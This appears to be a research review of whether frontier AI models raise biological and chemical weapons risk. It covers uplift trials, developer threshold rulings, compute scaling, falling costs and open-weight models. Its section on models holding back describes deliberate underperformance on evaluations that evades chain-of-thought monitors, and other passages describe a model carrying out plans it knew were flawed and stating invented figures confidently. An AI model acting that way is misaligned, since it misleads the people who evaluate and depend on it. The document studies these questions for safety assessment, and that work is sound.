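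Mistakes also had different consequences in the two studies. Zhang and colleagues' participants could raise their scores by trusting the models more, because the models usually outperformed them. In Active Site's laboratory, some people spent weeks working with the wrong DNA because they trusted the models.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria, according to the Hindustan Times. The institute's findings concern the quality of the written advice. A reliable protocol removes one cause of failure, but the microbiologist Michael Imperiale told the newspaper that the work is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

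### Current trials are small, and large trials are late

Developers can test a model before they release it, so the results for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Mythos Preview appeared along with the models. Independent researchers take longer to publish. Zhang et al. and Hong et al. both published in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI released o3, one of the main models in both trials. Participants in Active Site's trial got newer models as they came out, but GPT-5 arrived only on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

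Newer models also answer virology questions much better than o3 did, so the Active Site trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with today's models. Even when the trial was new, Hong and colleagues warned against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The more recent trial of Mythos Preview tested written work, so we can't assume its results apply to laboratory work.

### Is tacit knowledge the real barrier?

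Many biologists think models will make little difference because the hardest parts of laboratory work can't be written down. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that protocols for most of the relevant techniques were published decades ago. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by working beside someone experienced. Even moving a little liquid between containers depends on speed, temperature and the liquid's thickness, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right.

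The best historical evidence comes from state weapons programmes. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes two weapons that Soviet scientists designed at a Russian institute for production elsewhere. The production sites received extensive protocols and samples, but their staff could not make the weapons until the designers came to work with them. At one site this took five years, including three spent adapting the process to local equipment and conditions. Some of the missing knowledge was held by individuals who didn't know they had it, and some existed only in teams and was lost when they split up. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a novice can't tell whether a model's advice is correct, and that even correct advice doesn't confer skill.

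In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply that developers have relied too heavily on this barrier in their safety assessments. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, their argument starts from the point that knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. They divide practical skill into separate abilities and argue that a model can describe many of them.

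Two kinds of evidence are relevant to whether expert-level answers help a novice in practice. A Norwegian extremist with no scientific training used online sources to carry out difficult chemistry and build a bomb. More recently, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task in a set of conversations.

Neither the Norwegian's case nor Brent and McKelvey's conversations show whether a model helps a novice in practice. The Norwegian succeeded before chatbots existed, so his case shows only that a persistent amateur can sometimes do without a teacher. It is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and he did not have to keep cells or viruses alive. Brent and McKelvey held the conversations themselves, so these show what a model can explain, but not what a novice would manage to ask or do.

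In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak separate skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a person working alone can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, while following a whole protocol reliably takes weeks to months, adapting one to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience would delay an attacker but not stop one.

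Active Site's results on growing cells support Jia and colleagues. Hong and colleagues expected this task to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet 55% of people with only the internet succeeded within eight weeks. Basic bench skill is evidently a smaller obstacle than many experts believed. The notebooks from the DNA task support Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices can't recognise bad advice. But this weakness matters less as models improve, because a novice who can't judge advice will still do well if the advice is nearly always right.

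None of these trials tested her broader argument, that the hardest part is producing a weapon at scale and making all the stages work together. Active Site provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one process. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, similarly calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path, and says the risk across the whole path is very hard to test. Her view is compatible with Brent and McKelvey's, because tacit knowledge could be a weak barrier to each separate task while the whole project remains difficult for other reasons.

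Automation could make bench skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into a molecular biology experiment and run the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, fixed some breakdowns and interpreted some results. Its developers demonstrated it only on DNA and similar molecules, not on living cells, and did not measure how much it would help a novice. A person who orders an experiment from such a laboratory needs little manual skill, but the laboratory's staff could notice a dangerous request.

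## How close are models to helping create new kinds of weapons?

Leading models probably can't yet replace the specialists a team would need to create a new kind of weapon, but they may be close. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 just below its novel-threat threshold, CB-2, and found the decision much less clear than for earlier models. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. Experts who tested the two models found both weak at coming up with original ideas. The models do much better on tasks with a measurable result, such as designing a protein that attaches to a chosen target.

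### Why exam questions can't settle it

A written test can check whether a model knows how to solve the problems involved in copying a known weapon, because others have already solved them. Nobody can write an answer key for a weapon that no one has made, so evaluators look instead at whether a model can judge which ideas will work, design something original, and keep a long project on course.

Good judgement about which research ideas to test saves time because most ideas fail. If 1 idea in 50 works and each takes a month to test, a team that picks ideas at random will need 50 months on average to find one that works. With an adviser whose suggestions work 1 time in 5, the team will need an average of 5 months. World-leading specialists are valuable largely because they can give this kind of advice.

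Long projects also depend on recovering from mistakes, because errors accumulate. An exam made up of separate questions can't measure this ability. If a model gets 90% of steps right and notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 98%, and it becomes about 70 times as likely to complete 50 steps in a row.

Many of the tests use harmless research problems that need similar skills, although a weapons project would need many others too.

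### Anthropic's ruling on Claude Mythos 5

A model meets the CB-2 threshold if it can replace the scarce specialists who are now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 concludes that the model can't do this in general but may now be able to in a few areas. The company also thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts working on a new biological weapon and materially improve their chances.

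A model below the threshold can still be quite dangerous. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under its earlier wording, which required only significant help and which Anthropic had replaced two weeks before. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low but very uncertain, and higher than for any previous model. It believed that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for instance by stealing the parameters.

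The evidence on whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from specialists who questioned the model, trials in which people wrote plans with its help, and two automated tests of biological design. The strongest single sign that it might have crossed the threshold came from an exercise about a crop disease.

### Six teams and a crop disease

The exercise paired six PhD biologists with six people skilled in using language models. Each pair had to design a complete strategy for protecting a crop against an imaginary engineered disease that resisted a certain kind of treatment. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, including two world-leading experts on closely related subjects. The other three were general microbiologists. Each pair used Mythos 5 and had 16 hours. Independent specialists graded the results.

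Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If that also holds for weapons research, a team could do without recruiting an expert.

Six pairs is a very small sample, though. If the specialist and generalist pairs were equally good, so that every finishing order was equally likely, general
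pairs would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance, because three of the 15 possible top twos contain only generalists. Even a result in which all three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs would occur by chance 5% of the time.

The danger is real if generalists are no longer much worse than specialists, even if they aren't better. Suppose a specialist pair would still beat a generalist pair two times out of three. Under a standard statistical model of rankings, two generalist pairs would then take the top two places about 8% of the time. The result is about 2.4 times as likely if the gap has closed as it is if specialists keep this advantage, which is weak evidence that the gap has closed.

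The lack of a group working without AI is a more serious problem. To show that a model closed a gap between specialists and generalists, researchers first have to measure the gap by giving both groups the same task without the model. The microbiologists might have written better plans even without AI, or their partners might have been better at using language models. Specialists may also have overruled good advice. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and a world-leading expert is probably less willing to defer.

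The graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days to produce without AI, or 72.5 on average. The pairs took sixteen hours, or two working days. If the graders were thinking of a team of two, the pairs worked about 36 times faster with AI. If they meant one person's labour, the speed-up was about 18-fold, because each pair used four person-days. Nobody measured how long the work takes without AI, so both figures depend on the graders' estimates.

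They also apply only to planning. If a project takes 500 working days and planning accounts for 72.5 of them, cutting the planning to two days shortens the whole project by just 14%. Someone would still have to grow the plants and test whether they resisted the disease. The exercise did not include this step, so it is unknown whether any of the six strategies would have worked.

### Trials with harmful scenarios

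Anthropic also had five teams use Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an expert in practical operations and an experienced user of language models. The teams said the model gave them moderate to high help at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. All five teams chose the same broad class of agent. That suggests the model steered them towards an obvious choice, although biologists with similar training might have chosen it anyway.

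In a trial on new chemical weapons, seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the internet-only group, but three people are too few to give a reliable baseline. The chemists' plans were plausible on paper but left physical and scaling problems that the model could not solve.

### Designing RNA and predicting viral shells

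The two automated tests came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Both used unpublished data, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

For the first task, the model received a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment, but was not told what the experiment was. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who had two to three hours to complete it. Each model had two hours of computing, a million tokens and eight separate attempts.

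Dyno graded the predictions with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the predicted order matches the true one. If d is the difference between a sequence's predicted rank and its true rank, and n is the number of sequences:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)]

A perfect ranking gives ρ = 1, and a random one gives about 0. If a model ranks four sequences correctly except for swapping the middle two, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

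On average, Mythos 5's predictions scored above the 90th percentile of the human participants, and its best designs scored above the 75th. One of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of the 57 people had. This could be luck, because even if Mythos 5 were no better than a typical participant, there would be a 12% chance that one of its eight attempts came first among all 65. Someone would also need a laboratory to test the eight designs and find the best one.

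In another version of the task, Anthropic gave the models eight graded reports by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and told them to improve on these. The models also had 24 hours of computing and two million tokens. Mythos 5's designs and its predictions for the best sequences both improved, though the extra time and tokens could explain part of the gain. Real design projects go through many such rounds, so the ability to learn from earlier results may matter more than the score on a first attempt.

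The second test used 1,000 variants of the protein shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy to deliver genes. Each model had to estimate the probability that each variant would assemble properly. Dyno scored these estimates by how often a variant that assembles properly received a higher probability than one that doesn't, so guessing would score 50%. Under all five sets of conditions, Mythos 5 had the highest median score of the models tested. It also beat a basic use of ESM-2, a specialised protein model.

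In some runs, the models could train their own tool on public data about a different type of the virus. The data were misleading for this task, and several earlier Claude models did worse with them than by reasoning alone, while Mythos 5's scores held steady. Anthropic saw this as a sign of better scientific judgement, because the model had avoided relying on a poor source. But this is a narrow kind of judgement, and no people took the test for comparison.

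A model would probably need to pass these tests to be able to design new biological agents, but passing may not be enough. Predicting whether a shell assembles is the simplest version of a much harder problem, because a working virus needs many other properties at the same time.

### Weak ideas and poor calibration

Specialists who questioned Mythos 5 described it as the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. It was particularly good at mastering the literature and combining knowledge from different fields. But it rarely proposed anything they considered new. When it went beyond published work, they needed their own expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation.

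The model's confidence was also a poor guide to whether it was right. Its first plans were too optimistic, and the reviewers repeatedly made it revise or withdraw them. It presented numbers with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up, so a chemist had to recalculate them to know which to trust. It tended to choose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. Sometimes it identified a flaw in a user's plan and carried out the plan anyway.

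A specialist with decades of experience is useful partly because they tell colleagues when an approach won't work, but Mythos 5 tended to accept whatever approach the user suggested. Anthropic kept the model below the CB-2 threshold mainly because its ideas were weak and its strategic judgement was poor. The company expected better software and prompting to reduce other faults, such as invented citations and losing track of requirements in long sessions.

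Anthropic also argued more generally that models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, as it had seen in software engineering. It added that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes expertise in both the science and the use of language models. This need for expertise is little reassurance about the teams CB-2 describes, because a well-funded team could hire people with both kinds.

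### The same verdict on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that this was probably right but found the evidence thin. It rested largely on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed how much the model helped with chemical weapons. A single expert who was unusually impressed or unimpressed could have changed the overall findings.

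The reviewers also thought the RNA test might underestimate the model. A million tokens cost about $50 at the time. Scientists in this field cost the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour, so two to three hours of a participant's time was worth $300 to $750. Models often do better on hard problems with larger thinking budgets, and a weapons team would have no reason to stop at $50. Running the test at several budgets would show whether the scores were still rising.

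Their strongest objection was the lack of independent review. Anthropic let outside groups examine a version close to the final Mythos 5.1 for some other risks, but disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Specialists from Deloitte had helped to test Mythos 5, but that is different from judging whether Anthropic drew the right conclusion. To judge that, a reviewer would need the unpublished data behind the conclusion and answers to follow-up questions. Independent review matters more when a decision is close, because the result depends on how Anthropic weighed the experts' opinions.

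Anthropic's latest CB-2 decision, from November 2026, is on Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and the testing firm Frontier Design examined the underlying model before release. That is more outside involvement than the reviewers found for 5.1, but it doesn't mean that any of these groups checked the CB-2 decision.

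For this ruling, Anthropic used two harmless exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 16 participants in each exercise, 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. These figures can't be compared with the 72.5 days from the crop exercise, because the tasks were different.

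No plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Unlike in the crop exercise, the highest-rated report came from a team with a subject expert, so specialist knowledge may still be an advantage. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work, such as exaggerating the novelty of a small variation on existing research.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have put the model above it. Each new model does a little better than the last, and he doubted that this method would reveal in advance when someone finds a way around the remaining weaknesses. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with ChatGPT agent in 2025 and treated the model as High without proof, whereas Anthropic still treats its models as below CB-2.

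### GPT-6.2 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for biological and chemical risk when it launched the model in November (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026). Several of the tests it used for the more serious risks were new, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them.

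Bio-Probe tests how well a model can judge which ideas will work. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. It can't have memorised the results, so this is a better test of foresight than questions based on published papers. But 21 results are too few to give a precise score. If each counted as one yes-or-no question, a score of 70% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points.

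EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent a method for a prediction task in computational biology, such as estimating a protein's stability. OpenAI grades the method's novelty separately from the accuracy of its predictions. Otherwise a model could score well by competently applying a standard method, or by proposing a new one that doesn't work.

Sequitur Research tested how much of a long project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, which would take several weeks in reality. It designed the experiment, operated the instruments, dealt with mistakes and interpreted the data without guidance after the start. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on this test would be concerning.

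OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would suggest ideas for new biological threats. The experts used short, open-ended prompts, as a non-specialist might. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known concepts into anything new.

This matches what Anthropic's experts found, but it leaves untested the important case of experts using the model as they normally would. Critical and CB-2 are mainly about capable teams, whose members would guide the model, reject its bad ideas and ask it to develop the good ones. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 gave more useful scientific help to people with more expertise. Two experts imitating beginners may therefore have received less useful help than experts working normally would.

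Mowshowitz, reviewing the GPT-6.2 system card, found only slight overall progress since GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's Critical-level biology tests, while Sequitur found large improvements. Both could be right, because a model could become much better at carrying out laboratory procedures without becoming better at thinking of new threats. A simulation may also make the model look more capable than it would be in a real laboratory, where equipment and living material behave in ways the simulation's designers did not foresee.

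He doubted that GPT-6.2 Astra deserved a Critical rating, but was not confident that it didn't. OpenAI has started preparing for a Critical model by developing four detailed scenarios to guide its safeguards.

### Choosing drugs and running long experiments

Ordinary drug research offers more evidence about models' judgement. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems taken from published research. In one, the model is given early results from a cancer drug project and has to predict how three related compounds will behave. Later experiments showed that one compound acted at a lower concentration, while another entered cells more easily and broke down more slowly, so neither was better in every respect.

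GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. GPT-6 Astra, the model just before GPT-6.2 Astra, was best at reconstructing molecules and explaining results, and had more trouble choosing compounds and predicting their properties. The same pattern was much stronger in the weapons tests. The problems come from 117 public papers and patents, though, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

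Models can already contribute to long projects when people set a clear goal. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a six-month project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments to make a common fluorescent protein more cheaply, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them. The cost fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

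People chose the problem, the measure of success and the limits on what GPT-5 could try. The largest improvement came when the model gained access to the internet and data analysis tools, but the team also improved two important ingredients at the same step. The project therefore shows that a model can improve a process over several rounds when it gets a measurement after each one, but not that GPT-5 could have chosen a worthwhile problem or invented the process.

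### Designing new proteins

Protein design is the clearest case of a general-purpose model producing something new that worked in a laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 had designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five medical targets. The model received the structure of each target and where the protein should attach, then wrote code to generate a shape. Of the 322 candidates that the research company Onava tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). At least one candidate bound to each target, but 18 of the 35 bound to the same one.

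GPT-6.2 designed the protein shapes, but a specialised model worked out which chains of amino acids should fold into them, and other specialised models helped to choose which candidates to make. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, although such rates depend on how strictly a team filters its designs and what it counts as binding.

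In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the amino acid sequences itself. When the proteins had shapes researchers already knew, 75 of 88 designs bound one target, but only 8 of 59 bound another. Of 107 proteins with one of three entirely new shapes, 14 (13.1%) bound. For one of these new shapes, the model produced two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. OpenAI offered this as evidence that the model did more than reproduce proteins from its training data.

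Some scientists question how far language models have learned the general rules of protein biology, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, a summary of a report in the journal Nature. OpenAI's Joy Jiao said the work demonstrates that the approach is possible, but that researchers still need specialised systems for important steps.

Binding is also only the first step in making a useful protein. A protein can attach to its target without changing the target's activity, as Markus Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*. Researchers would have to find out whether it attaches to other molecules, how stable it is and what it does in a living organism. People had also chosen the targets and marked the places to bind, and a new project needs good judgement to make these choices.

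The results provide little evidence about whether models make protein design possible for more people, because the study had no group doing the same work without GPT-6.2. Existing specialised design tools often perform better. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* points out that using and combining those tools takes substantial expertise, while a general model can switch tasks in response to a written request. If so, general models may mainly replace skill in running the software. CB-2 concerns a rarer kind of expertise, knowing what to design and whether it will work.

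### Could the models be holding back?

All of these findings depend on the models having done their best. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and one that does might deliberately do badly. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. OpenAI saw more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, according to Infobae.

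There is some evidence that models could fail a test on purpose, though recognising a test doesn't mean they will. Anthropic saw the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of dual-use and harmful biology tasks, but did not think this changed its conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, when told to do badly in a test, could do so without being detected by the systems that monitor its chain of thought. Because the model was following an instruction, this doesn't show that it does so by itself.

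Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on OpenAI's biology tests. It showed small gains on those tests and large ones on Sequitur's, and he thinks the best explanation is that the model detected it was being tested and was less inclined to do well. However, the tests measured different skills, and some had so few questions that chance could hide a real improvement. His explanation would be more convincing if the model did worse on a task labelled as weapons research than on the same task with a harmless label.

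Even a modest chance of underperformance makes a low score less reassuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 20% chance of having crossed the threshold. A model that has crossed it scores low 10% of the time when it performs at full ability, and a model that has not crossed it scores low 95% of the time. After a low score, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold falls to 2.6%. If a model that has crossed it also underperforms in 30% of tests, the probability falls only to 8.9%.

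Harmless tasks reduce this problem, because reluctance to help with weapons research would not obviously make a model worse at protecting a crop. Anthropic ran the crop exercise and both of Dyno's tests on the final version of Mythos 5, partly because refusals were unlikely to affect the results. Mythos 5 was weak at original ideas in the crop exercise too, so reluctance is probably not the main cause. That conclusion is less certain for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the two experts who found its ideas weak had asked it directly about biological threats.

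## How do thinking time, cost and open weights affect when the threshold is crossed?

A model can be below a danger threshold with a small thinking budget and above it with a large one, so when it crosses depends partly on how much computation the user can afford. The cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year, so many more people can afford abilities that once needed a large budget. Open-weight models reach some of the same scores in biology within months, and their developers can't monitor or withdraw them. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data would help, but much less once a model can search the web.

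### More thinking, higher scores

When OpenAI announced o1, it plotted the model's accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition against the computation spent on each problem. Accuracy rose steadily on a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the computation by the same factor. The curve roughly follows:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(thinking budget)

Here b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in tokens, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens helps about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. OpenAI (2025) reported in its o3 announcement that it had increased both reinforcement learning and thinking time by another factor of ten and that performance was still improving.

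The gain from extra computation depends heavily on the subject. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score on the mathematics competition from 74% to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. On GPQA Diamond, taking the most common of 64 answers added less than a point.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured such curves at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more inference compute than evaluators normally allow. The models could answer each question repeatedly, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

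| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points |
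| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 6 points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scored 50% with 64,000 tokens and improved at that rate would reach 60% with about 2.5 million. If an evaluator had chosen 60% as a sign of danger, a test at the usual token budget would not show that the model could reach it. The FrontierMath figure is much less certain, because the researchers used only 12 problems.

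All six models stopped improving on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six levelled off somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens when they received no feedback. On TerminalBench, every model was still improving at 10 million tokens. The two oldest models levelled off early on FrontierMath, while newer ones generally kept improving. A token budget that was large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, so testing with a fixed budget will understate progress.

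These curves overstate performance in one respect, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of a model's answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with feedback on whether the model was right and 9 points without it. A novice in a laboratory has nobody to check the model's answers and gets feedback from failed experiments only after days of work, so the curves without feedback are a better guide to biology.

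None of the seven tests in the study covers hazardous biology, and it is hard to guess which curve biology would follow. Models answer the questions in both Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench without tools, yet one curve kept rising and the other was flat. Longer thinking improves the inference needed to troubleshoot an experiment, but thinking beyond a short period usually doesn't help a model recall an obscure fact.

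This affects published results for open-weight models. Meta and Reflection AI both limited answers to 65,536 tokens in their biology tests. Meta chose the highest limit that the developers of its comparison models had used, to avoid underestimating reasoning. That limit is ample if virology scores respond to more tokens as HealthBench scores do, but it may lower results by several points if they respond as scores on Humanity's Last Exam do. Publishing scores at several token limits would settle the question. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this, and outside reviewers suggested it for Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1.

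Tools matter for the same reason. ChatGPT agent, for example, did better than o3 in long literature searches. A claim that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold is therefore incomplete without the budget and tools used in the test. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at small budgets indicate what people with few resources could do, while results at large budgets indicate what a well-funded group could do. By that reasoning, a test for the known-threat threshold should use a budget a novice could afford, and a test for the novel-threat threshold should use as much as a state programme might spend.

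### What $1,000 of thinking will cost

For Epoch AI, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If C₀ is the cost today, the cost after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ / 13ᵗ

Help that costs $1,000 in thinking time today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years, if the trend continued and applied to that kind of help.

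*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, which would bring the $1,000 down to $100–$200 in one year and $10–$40 in two. Epoch AI's earlier *LLM inference price trends* found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. It compared prices per token, so unlike *The Price of Progress*, it didn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

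The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell much faster than the average of 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach this score for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for about 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. The 75% is adjusted for guessing and corresponds to answering 81.25% of questions correctly, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

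The main reason is probably that this score was close to the best any model could achieve in early 2025. Across the five tests, the cost of reaching a given level fell by an average of 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first reached it, but by only 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and his co-author Luke Emberson suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up, though they did not test this explanation.

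The pattern explains only part of the fall in cost. If the quarterly rate of decline had slowed steadily from 66% towards 32%, the cost would have dropped about 140-fold in 18 months. Developers may also have trained small models to do well on questions like GPQA's, and comparing a single pair of models can give an unusually large figure by chance. Still, an ability that has only just crossed a danger threshold is also new, so its cost could at first fall faster than 13-fold a year.

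Evidence suggests that people save less than the headline figure implies. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that the available data do not establish any fall in the price of a completed task after adjusting for quality. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about electronic circuits, suggests why. The typical fully correct answer costs 5.2 cents from older models and 3.9 cents from recent ones, because cheaper models now get questions right. On any one question, however, a correct answer has become more expensive, because answer length has grown faster than token prices have fallen. The large savings come from switching to the cheapest model that can do the job.

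The hardest questions also remain expensive. On *Razavi-Bench*'s 150 answers, a score of about 88% costs less than $3 and 95% costs about $8, while the last 3.5 points cost another $20. Each extra point therefore costs about 70 cents between 88% and 95%, and nearly $6 after that. If the questions that determine whether a weapon works are among the hardest, answering them may stay expensive for longer than the average cost per question suggests.

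For a determined attacker, $1,000 is a small sum compared with the cost of a laboratory. The fall in cost matters more for long projects, which may need thousands of answers, and for people who would never have spent $1,000. It also helps evaluators look ahead, because if costs keep falling at Epoch AI's average rate, a test run at 13 times the normal budget shows roughly what a normal budget will buy a year from now.

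### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model's parameters. DeepSeek-R1 was the first widely used open-weight reasoning model. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, about four months after o1-preview, and it did almost as well on GPQA Diamond.

The protections that OpenAI and Anthropic added in 2025, such as classifiers and account bans, work only while the company runs the model. Someone who runs a downloaded model avoids them, chooses how long the model can think, and can remove its refusals with further training. If a developer later finds that the model had crossed a threshold, the developer can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

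OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risk of its open-weight GPT-OSS models before releasing them in August 2025. It retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in hazardous biology, as a skilled attacker might, and let it browse the web. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold, and was at most slightly better in biology than existing open-weight models.

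Few attackers have OpenAI's skills or computers, so this was a much harder test than asking the released model questions. But the conclusion covered only one model and depended on the uncertain ruling that o3 was below High. Some newer open-weight models have scored higher than o3 on virology questions.

Meta left retraining out of its assessment of Code World Model because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It intends to look at retraining in future. The assumption is weak for a model that people can copy freely, because one expert can retrain it and share the result with people who lack the skill.

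Results on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months in laboratory troubleshooting. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 3 points below o3, which came out four months earlier. In November 2026, the best open-weight model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol had in mid-2026 and about 5 points below GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is rough because the models took different versions and parts of the test.

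Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in rare expertise, judging by the 20-point gap on World-Class Biology. They may therefore reach the known-threat threshold soon after closed models but take longer to reach the novel-threat threshold, which depends on knowledge that only a few specialists have.

Hardware somewhat delays when people can run highly capable models at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models small enough for a home graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on several general measures, including GPQA. The strongest open-weight models are much larger. Reflection AI's Beam, for example, has 501 billion parameters, which take up about 250 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each, so most people would have to rent computers to run it.

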